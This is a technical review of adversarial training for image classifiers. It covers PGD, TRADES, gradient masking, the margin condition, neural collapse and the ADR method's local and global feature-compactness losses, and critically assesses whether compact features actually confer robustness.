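# Local and global feature compactness in adversarial training

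## Crafted perturbations, adversarial training and compact features

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm slightly alters the images to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. This is the most widely studied defence against such alterations, but classifiers trained this way still make many errors. Researchers have therefore tried also requiring the network's features, the numbers it computes at an inner layer before producing a label, to be compact. Local compactness means that an image and its altered copies have nearly the same features. Global compactness means that images of the same class have similar features, which differ clearly from those of other classes.

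### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase GoogLeNet's error, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in that direction. On the network's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to a figure caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

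Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker can shift the sum by ε*mn* by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The shift grows with the number of pixels, although each pixel changes by only ε, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values.

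Anyone who claims that a model resists such changes first has to specify which changes count. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, meaning a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In nearly all the work on compactness, the attacker aims for any wrong label and may change every pixel by up to a perturbation budget ε. This is called an l-infinity budget because the l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change at any one pixel.

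On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps between black and full intensity. Many papers round this to 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3. This is much larger, but an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget above 0.5 would be too large, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

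The standard assumption is the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They acknowledge that real attackers need not respect a limit on how much each pixel changes, and that robustness within the limit does not imply robustness outside it. However, they argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

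### PGD and adversarial training

Finding the worst perturbation within the budget is an optimisation problem, and the standard tool for it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Write *h* for the network, θ for its weights, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. Let *L* be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. PGD starts from a random point near *x* and repeats the update

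$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(h_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after *t* steps. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the sign function keeps that direction but discards the size. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves per step. The set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains all images within the budget, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, all on the 0 to 255 scale. Without the projection, seven such steps could move a pixel 14 levels, which exceeds the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda image with a single step of this kind, with α equal to ε, which they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

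Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(h_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big],$$

where 𝔼 denotes the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the altered image *x′* with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights that keep even this highest loss low. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights to reduce the loss on the results, and starts again with the next batch. The adversarial examples are always fresh, because examples made against last week's weights may be harmless to today's.

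PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so even when the training loss is low, some allowed perturbation of a training image could still do much damage. To check whether PGD misses much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that attacks which use only gradients would rarely do much better. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated points of much higher loss that PGD does not find, and much of the later argument about defences depends on this possibility.

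Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. This model therefore classifies almost a fifth of the test images correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly after an attack.

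### TRADES

Much of the work on compactness builds on a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some images the model gets wrong before anyone touches them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary, the frontier between one label and the next, that a perturbation within the budget can carry them over. TRADES has one term for each group. In the form that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, give it, with the weight written as β, the objective is

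$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(h_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and is zero when they agree. TRADES compares the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the clean image, rather than with the correct label as in plain adversarial training, so the second term does not involve the label. The attack therefore looks for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the clean one. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself.

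The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Comparing two defences therefore requires both numbers, since a gain in one may only reflect a different β.

### Local and global compactness

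TRADES acts on the network's final output, while compactness losses act earlier in the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the combined method ADR, splits the network at a chosen inner layer. The first part, *f*, turns an image into features, and the second part, *g*, turns those features into a prediction, so the whole network is *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). The paper starts from an earlier observation that an image and its adversarial example, almost identical as pixels, grow further apart as they pass through the layers, until *g* receives two quite different inputs. Local compactness means that *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*), the features of an image and of its adversarial examples, are close together. Global compactness means that features are close together within a class and far apart between classes.

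Suppose that *f* returned only two numbers for each image, so that every image became a point on a plane, and that *g* labelled a point "cat" if its first coordinate was below 3 and "dog" if it was above. Most cats sit near (1, 1) and most dogs near (5, 1). If the worst perturbation within the budget can move a point by 2.5 units, a cat at (1, 1) can end up at (3.5, 1) and be labelled "dog". Training for local compactness might cut the largest movement to 0.5, which would protect this cat but not an outlier at (2.8, 1), which could still cross the boundary. Global compactness would move the outlier towards the other cats. Global compactness alone would achieve little here, because if movements of 2.5 units were still possible, even cats packed tightly around (1, 1) could all cross.

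Another reason Bui and colleagues gave for combining local and global compactness was that local compactness alone might let the features of a class scatter across the whole space, which would hurt accuracy on both clean and altered images.

In the example, 0.5 was assumed to be the largest movement any allowed perturbation could cause. In training, nobody knows the largest movement, and the loss measures only the movement that one attack, usually PGD, produces. Weights will lower this loss if they make all movements small, but also if they allow large movements that PGD does not find.

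### Why robust accuracy can only overstate robustness

The same difficulty affects testing. A model's true robustness is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is usually infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robustness and depends on the attack. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

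In that case the stronger attack lowered the figure modestly. The drop can be far larger under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are misleading or useless to an attack. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist within the budget, so the model only appears robust.

Li and colleagues found that TRADES itself can produce networks that seem more robust than they are because their gradients are unreliable. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, using identical settings but different random seeds. The first had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The second had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. One component of AutoAttack that uses no gradients reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2% by itself. If the gradients were reliable, PGD should have been the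 stronger attack because it uses them. Seven in ten runs at these settings had this problem. They traced it to the loss term that pulls the clean and altered predictions together. A local compactness loss applies the same kind of pull to features, which suggests that it could cause the same problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because the failures became rarer as Li and colleagues raised the weight β on the TRADES term.

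A fixed attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, so an adaptive attack is a better test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and no limits except those of the threat model. The attack's designer works out why existing attacks might fail on the particular model and modifies them accordingly.

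Athalye and colleagues found that adding a component to adversarial training can make a model less robust. One defence recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros and then trained adversarially on the recoded images. Its inventors reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, but when they replaced the recoding with a smooth approximation to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the recoding kept 47%, so the recoding had made the model less robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later got past all thirteen published defences they examined, and noted that many combinations with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation was that a model trained against an attack that often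 fails does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

Compactness losses act only during training and leave behind an ordinary network, so they avoid one source of gradient masking, a recoding step that blocks the gradients. But TRADES also leaves an ordinary network, and some of Li and colleagues' runs still masked their gradients. When a compactness loss raises robust accuracy, it may have made the features harder to push across a class boundary, or it may only have made damaging perturbations harder for PGD to find.

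## Judging the argument that compact features resist attack

The example of the cats and dogs on the plane is a special case of a general argument, which gives an exact condition under which compact features protect a classifier. The mathematics is sound, but showing that a trained network meets the condition is much harder, because this depends on the farthest that any allowed perturbation can move the features.

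### The margin condition

The argument is simplest for a nearest-centre classifier, which has one centre per class and assigns each image to the class whose centre is closest to the image's features. The argument assumes that any two centres are at least a distance *D* apart, that each clean image's features lie within a distance *r* of the correct centre, and that no perturbation within the budget moves an image's features by more than δ, the feature displacement.

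An attacker can then push the features at most *r* + δ away from the correct centre. Every other centre is at least *D* from the correct one, so by the triangle inequality it is at least *D* − (*r* + δ) from the altered features. The correct centre remains the closest if *r* + δ is smaller than *D* − (*r* + δ), which gives

$$r + \delta < \frac{D}{2}.$$

If *D* = 10 and *r* = 2, the altered features lie within 2 + δ of the correct centre and at least 8 − δ from any other, so the classifier is certain to be right if δ is below 3. At δ = 4, features that began 2 units from the correct centre, in the direction of a wrong one, can end up 6 units from the correct centre and only 4 from the wrong one. But the attacker may only be able to push them sideways, so a network that doesn't meet the condition can still be robust, though this isn't guaranteed.

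Global compactness affects *r* and *D*, while local compactness affects δ. In the example, tightening the classes from *r* = 2 to *r* = 1 would raise the permitted displacement from 3 to 4. Moving the centres from 10 to 12 units apart would have the same effect.

Only the ratios between the three distances matter. If a network multiplied all its features by ten, *D*, *r* and δ would all grow tenfold and the same perturbations would succeed. Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed as a general rule that tighter classes and wider separation improve robustness. Smith left tests of the rule to future work, but gave defensive distillation as an example. This defence divides a network's logits, the class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, by a constant *T* during training. It drops the division afterwards, so the scores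 come out about *T* times larger. Smith took the larger values to mean greater separation between classes, but the same factor multiplies the displacement. A 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner had a 100% success rate on distilled networks, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) recount in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) stated a version of the condition that does not refer to centres. They defined an image's adversarial polytope as the set of all features that an attacker can reach from that image within the budget. Let λ be the largest distance from the middle of this set to the edge of a convex region around it, and let *m* be the distance between the features of the two closest images from different classes. If *m* is greater than 2λ, the polytopes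 of differently labelled images cannot overlap, so there is some boundary that no such perturbation can cross.

The condition *m* > 2λ is nearly the same as the previous one. If all features lie within *r* of centres that are at least *D* apart, the features of two images from different classes are at least *D* − 2*r* apart. Putting *D* − 2*r* for *m* and δ for λ gives *D* − 2*r* > 2δ, or *r* + δ < *D*/2. In the worked example *m* is 6, so λ has to stay below 3. The version by Mustafa and colleagues only ensures that a safe boundary exists, and training may put the boundary somewhere else. Their prototype conformity loss, which pulls features towards a learned class centre and away from the others, also has no term for λ, the attacker's reach, and acts only on *m*.

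### The largest displacement is the weak premise

Anyone can compute *D* from the centres and estimate *r* by running clean test images through the network. There is no comparable way to obtain δ, because it is a maximum over every perturbation in the budget and must hold for images the network has never seen.

The feature movement that PGD produces during training can't establish the guarantee, because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves the features most. If PGD never moves the features by more than 1 in the worked example, the condition seems to hold, since 2 + 1 is less than 5. But a perturbation that PGD missed might move the features by 4, and 2 + 4 is greater than 5. Even if PGD found the largest displacement around every training image, the guarantee could fail on new images if the network stretched distances more around them.

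Khan and colleagues made the dependence on stretching precise. Suppose a classifier's answer cannot change while the features stay within a straight-line distance γ of where they started, and the network moves features at most *L* times as far as the pixels move. Then the answer cannot change while the pixels stay within γ/*L* of where they started, measured the same way. In the worked example, γ is 3. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, so *L* could be at most about 1.7 for the guarantee to cover all such perturbations. Khan and colleagues stress that with no limit on *L*, we can infer nothing about robustness to pixel changes from a margin in feature space.

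Computing the smallest valid *L* exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, so Khan and colleagues tried to keep stretching low at sampled points. For each training image, they created one neighbour by adding random noise and penalised the network if the features moved more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels. After training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded this limit, and the average stretch was 0.081. An attacker looks for the largest stretch, which must be higher than the average.

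The penalty worked best on MNIST, where only 25% of pairs broke the limit. A nearest-centre model trained with it kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, where every model without the penalty was close to zero. On CIFAR-10 the penalised model also did better under PGD. However, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, needed an average perturbation of length 0.194 with or without the penalty. Requiring a smaller *L* is not enough to fix this, because it also shrinks the distances between classes and therefore the margin γ.

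A small *r* does not solve this, as with the tightly packed cats. Even *r* = 0 would only raise the permitted displacement from 3 to 5. A network could map every clean image exactly to its class centre and still map a slightly altered copy to the other side of feature space.

### Neural collapse: compact features without robustness

Standard networks nearly do this. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after a network has learned to classify all its training images correctly. At the last inner layer, the features of each class converge to their mean. The class means end up equally far from their common midpoint, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible (96.4 degrees for ten classes). The last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean, and the network's predictions match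 those of a nearest-centre classifier.

Under neural collapse, *r* in the margin condition is almost zero, *D* is as large as possible for features of a given length, and the network behaves as the nearest-centre classifier that the argument assumes. If each of ten centres is a distance *R* from the midpoint, any two of them are 1.49*R* apart, and an attacker has to move the features by at least 0.745*R* to change the label. Early work suggested that neural collapse would help against attacks.

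Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, they trained each network for 400 epochs, or passes through the data, which is long enough for collapse to appear, and ran each setting three times independently. They compared standard training, adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES with β = 6, and measured the features of clean and altered training images throughout training. The main attack was ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

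With standard training, the features of clean images collapsed as expected. Random noise about as large as the perturbations hardly disturbed this arrangement, but PGD destroyed it and reduced accuracy to zero. Su and colleagues then regrouped the altered images by the label the network now gave them. The features had jumped to another class rather than scattering, which Su and colleagues called cluster leaping. The mean of each new group pointed in almost the same direction as the clean mean of the class it had been mistaken for. This was not guaranteed, since PGD was set up only to raise the loss on the correct label, not to target any other class.

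They then used the attack to push every image towards the next class in the list, so that each class received the same number of images. The attack succeeded every time. The means of the altered images were again at nearly equal angles, close to the directions of the target classes, but at unequal distances from the midpoint. The features around each mean were more spread out than those of clean images. In these networks, the attack therefore moves features by a distance comparable to that between the centres, and a value of *r* near zero does not prevent this.

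Networks adversarially trained with PGD, by contrast, reached perfect accuracy on both clean and altered training images, and the features of both collapsed. The two sets of class means coincided, although the features of the altered images clustered less tightly around them. Local and global compactness losses aim for this outcome, but plain adversarial training reached it without either loss, at least on the training images.

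TRADES produced no such collapse, although it also drove both terms of its loss close to zero on the training images. The spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, was about ten times as large as under adversarial training for both clean and altered images, and the class means did not approach the regular arrangement. Su and colleagues concluded that a network does not need neural collapse to be robust. TRADES therefore does not work by pushing *r* all the way to zero, but compactness may still matter, because ten times a nearly vanishing spread could be small compared with *D*.

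All these measurements come from training images. On test images, standard networks did not collapse fully even without an attack, and adversarially trained networks departed further from the pattern. Their accuracy was perfect on altered training images but below 40% on altered test images. Late in training, robust accuracy on the test images rose slightly while the angles between class means became less regular. So a network can satisfy the margin condition almost perfectly on the images and perturbations it trained on, and still fail on most new ones. A compactness loss computed on the same training images has little left to correct there, so any benefit must come from changing how the network handles images it has not seen.

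### Are the early layers more robust?

Su and colleagues also tested the layers before the last one, assigning each image to the class whose mean features at that layer were nearest. In the standard networks, this method classified about 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly at early layers, for both training and test images, while the network's own output was almost always wrong. The spread within classes shrinks steadily from one layer to the next, so the early layers were also the least compact, and within a single network the more compact layers were more fragile.

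Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, turned a similar observation into a defence. Their method flags an image as altered if its features across the layers do not resemble those of any class. It then labels the image by a vote among three middle layers, using the nearest class mean in each. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 with this defence had 80.0% clean accuracy and 46.1% under a 20-step variant of PGD at 8/255, compared with 4.9% for the network's own output under attack. A ResNet-20 whose last few layers all showed collapse had a robust accuracy of 44.2%, so the tighter clusters brought no advantage.

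These figures do not measure white-box robustness, because in both studies the attack targeted the network's final output and ignored the layers that did the classifying. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports attacks on each layer in turn. Attacking late layers left the predictions of early layers mostly intact, but attacking early layers changed them. An attacker who knew that middle layers would decide the label would target those layers. The paper also combined the predictions of many layers into a defence, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found it less robust than claimed, because gradient masking had inflated the original results. The 40% that Su and colleagues measured is best read as evidence of where in the network an ordinary attack does its damage.

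### Theory on collapse and robustness

Recent theory helps explain why collapse and fragility can occur together. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) studies a three-layer network whose first two layers are very wide. It proves that when the training loss and its gradient are both small, the spread within classes is also small. For data with well-separated classes, it also proves that collapse and a vanishing test loss can occur together. Tight classes are thus a by-product of fitting the training data well, which a standard network does without training on adversarial examples. The theorems concern only clean inputs, so they do not constrain δ.

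*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) makes the best theoretical case for a link between compact features and robustness. It argues that if the features of a class vary little, the function that the network computes is nearly flat around the training images, so PGD has only small gradients to follow and finds fewer adversarial examples. This alone describes only gradient masking. The paper also gives a stronger result, that no adversarial examples exist within the attack budget if the function's total variation, a measure of how much it changes across the data, is below a certain bound. The bound holds only in some settings, and the paper notes that the relation between total variation and how the layers stretch distances can be complicated. Su and colleagues' standard networks had almost no spread within classes, but PGD still fooled them every time, so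 their functions cannot have been flat over the whole budget.

Defence designers disagree about whether the geometry of neural collapse is desirable. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, induces the equal angles between class centres to gain robustness. *CCAR* (2026) rejects this arrangement because it spreads information about every class over all the feature dimensions. *CCAR* instead forces the features into separate blocks, on the theory that the nearly empty dimensions between them will absorb perturbations. Both arguments concern the positions of clean features, but the margin condition also requires a bound on δ.

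### Predicting robustness from feature distances

Two groups have reported that they could rank networks by robustness from the distances between each network's clean features, without attacking the networks. This is further evidence for the argument, since such a ranking should be possible if compact features resist attack.

In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that adds the average spreads of two classes, subtracts the distance between their centres, and averages the result over all pairs of classes. Apart from some rescaling, this is 2*r* − *D*, the negative of the margin *m* in Mustafa and colleagues' condition, so a lower score should mean a more robust network. They computed the score for ten architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and compared it with the success rate of PGD. Under l-infinity budgets, the correlation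 was 0.89 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on MNIST and 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST. Under l2 budgets, it was 0.97 or 0.98 on all three.

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, found that the older score did not hold up on their own networks. Their table of six CIFAR-10 networks implies a correlation of only about 0.04 between ROBY and accuracy under attack. They proposed a replacement,

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\,\mathrm{IntraD})},$$

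where IntraD is the average distance of features from the centre of their class, and InterD is the average distance of the class centres from their common midpoint. Because it is a ratio, multiplying all the features by a constant does not change it. They compared it with the average accuracy under four attacks: PGD, a related gradient attack, the attack by Carlini and Wagner, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On five image datasets, with six or seven architectures each, RDI put the networks in exactly the same order as their accuracy under attack. Song and colleagues gave no correlation coefficient.

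Both studies used weak attacks. Chen and colleagues' l-infinity PGD succeeded on only 39% of images against their most resistant CIFAR-10 network, an undefended network with standard training, whereas Su and colleagues brought standard networks to zero accuracy. Song and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, three times the usual one, but ran PGD for ten steps of 0.0025, which can move a pixel at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. An undefended AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, kept 27% accuracy. The rankings therefore show which undefended networks take a little longer to fool. A stronger attack would probably have brought them all close to zero accuracy, making it impossible to rank them.

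A better check is to see whether a score responds to a change known to improve robustness, such as adversarial training. Chen and colleagues trained each of their networks with and without it. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training lowered the average ROBY score of the ten networks only from 0.427 to 0.409, and the score for MobileNetV2 rose. Scores varied much more among the standard networks, from 0.209 to 0.627. By this measure, a standard ResNet101 is far more robust than an adversarially trained SqueezeNet, which scored 0.600. RDI did better, giving nearly all the adversarially trained networks higher values than their standard counterparts.

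Even a perfect correlation across networks would not show that adding a compactness loss helps. The networks in these comparisons differ in depth, width and design, any of which could affect both feature distances and robustness. Adversarial training also raised RDI without any term for compactness, which suggests that robustness may cause compact features rather than result from them.

Adding RDI to the loss also changes what a high value means. If a network was not trained for RDI, a high value may be a sign that it has learned features that are hard to move. Once RDI is part of the loss, training can raise it simply by gathering the clean features more tightly, without changing δ. Song and colleagues suggest using RDI in training as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation, but they have not tried it. Su and colleagues' standard networks suggest that a network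 trained this way could still be easy to attack. Their training images had almost no spread within classes, which would put RDI close to its maximum of 1, yet PGD changed the label of almost all of those images.

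## Building local and global compactness into adversarial training

Unlike a loss built on RDI, the Adversary Divergence Reduction Network (ADR) also penalises the feature displacement that an attack produces during training. Despite its name, ADR is a training method. Bui and colleagues kept an existing classifier and the adversarial training loop, and added four losses to the usual one.

### One training step

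Before training, the user chooses the inner layer that separates *f* from *g*. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of 128 labelled images.
2. Attack the current network to make an altered copy *x′* of each image *x*.
3. Pass the originals and the copies through *f* and *g*, keeping both the features and the predictions.
4. Compute the five losses and add them up.
5. Update the weights of *f* and *g* together to reduce the sum.

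The attack can be either PGD or the one from TRADES. Bui and colleagues ran ten steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and twenty steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST.

Both attacks target the output of *g*, so neither searches for the copy whose features have moved farthest. A perturbation might move the features far in a direction to which *g* is currently insensitive, and the attack would have no gradient toward it. The displacement measured in training can therefore be smaller than δ even when the attack fully optimizes its own objective.

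The sum to be minimised is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{lc}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{lc}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{gb}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gb}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{conf}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conf}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{smt}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smt}},$$

where each λ is a weight that the user sets. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on both versions of each image:

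$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x'),y) + \ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only the altered images, so ADR differs from plain adversarial training even without a compactness loss.

### The two compactness losses

The local compactness loss is the average distance between the features of an image and those of its altered copy:

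$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{lc}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|f(x) - f(x')\|_p\big].$$

The subscript *p* stands for the norm, the rule for measuring distance. With *p* = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance.

The global compactness loss compares different images. It takes pairs of clean images from the minibatch and averages the distances between their features, with a weight that depends on the labels:

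$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gb}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_{ij}\,\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_p\big], \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = y_j,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For any α between 0 and 1, a mixed pair has a negative weight, so the loss falls when two images of different classes move apart. Bui and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes this weight −1/99, or about −0.01. They do not explain the choice, but some imbalance is necessary because, with ten classes, nine pairs in ten are mixed. If the weights were equal in size, the distances between classes would outweigh those within classes.

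Bui and colleagues feared that features might scatter without a global loss, because the local loss compares each image only with its own copy. Images of cats could lie anywhere, even among the dogs, without changing the local loss, as long as each copy stayed near its original. But the local loss doesn't reward scattering either, and the cross-entropy limits it because *g* has to tell the classes apart. The feared damage did not appear in an MNIST experiment that added only the local loss to adversarial training, where clean accuracy rose slightly from 99.27% to 99.41%.

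### A worked minibatch

Take a minibatch of four images with two features each. Class A lies at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and class B at (4, 0) and (4, 2). With straight-line distances, the six pairs are:

| Pair | Distance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) and A (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| B (4, 0) and B (4, 2) | 2.000 | 1 | 2.000 |
| A (0, 0) and B (4, 0) | 4.000 | −1/99 | −0.040 |
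| A (0, 0) and B (4, 2) | 4.472 | −1/99 | −0.045 |
| A (1, 0) and B (4, 0) | 3.000 | −1/99 | −0.030 |
| A (1, 0) and B (4, 2) | 3.606 | −1/99 | −0.036 |

The contributions add up to 2.848, and dividing by six gives a global loss of about 0.475. (A program that also pairs each image with itself would divide the same distances among more pairs and get 0.356, which only rescales the loss.)

Nearly all of the loss comes from the two same-class pairs. Moving the image at (4, 2) to (4, 1), closer to the other image in its class, would cut the loss to 0.309. Moving all of class B one unit farther from class A would cut it only to 0.468. At α = 0.99, the global loss therefore mostly pulls images of the same class together and only weakly pushes the classes apart.

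Now suppose that the attack moves the features of the four images by 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 units, in the order they were introduced. The local loss is the average, 1.0. If the image at (1, 0) moves its 1.5 units straight towards class B, it lands at (2.5, 0), which is 2.0 from the centre of its own class and 1.8 from the centre of B, so a nearest-centre classifier would misclassify it. If every image had instead moved by exactly 1 unit, in any direction, the local loss would still be 1.0, but the classifier would get all four right. The margin condition depends on the largest displacement, which can't be determined from the average.

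### The clustering assumption

The compactness losses act on *f* and do not specify where *g* should place its boundaries. To guide that placement, Bui and colleagues borrowed the clustering assumption from semi-supervised learning, in which most training images have no labels. They credit the assumption to *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005). Under this assumption, data form clusters and points in the same cluster share a label, so a good boundary runs through the sparsely populated gaps between clusters. ADR uses two losses to apply this assumption to features instead of pixels.

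One of them penalises unsure predictions. Its measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the network puts everything on one label and largest when it spreads its probability evenly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conf}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-h(x')^{\top}\log h(x') - h(x)^{\top}\log h(x)\big].$$

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 prediction 0.33, and a 99–1 prediction 0.06. Predictions are usually close to even near a decision boundary, so lowering the entropy at the training images tends to push the boundary away from them. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) introduced the entropy penalty to learn from unlabelled data.

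There is a loophole, which Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe. A network can be entirely confident at a training image and still switch to another label a tiny distance away. The entropy at the image is then low although the boundary runs right beside it. Shu and colleagues therefore paired the entropy penalty with a penalty on abrupt changes, and ADR copies the pairing:

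$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x')\big)\big].$$

This smoothness loss comes from *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017). The method searches, without using a label, for the small perturbation that changes the prediction most, then penalises that change. ADR reuses the altered copies it already has instead of running a separate search. If the attack is PGD, those copies are the ones that most raise the loss on the correct label, but they may not change the prediction most.

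The smoothness loss is essentially the second term of TRADES with β = 1. Applying ADR to plain adversarial training therefore adds a TRADES-style penalty as well as the compactness losses, and any comparison of the full method with plain adversarial training measures their combined effect.

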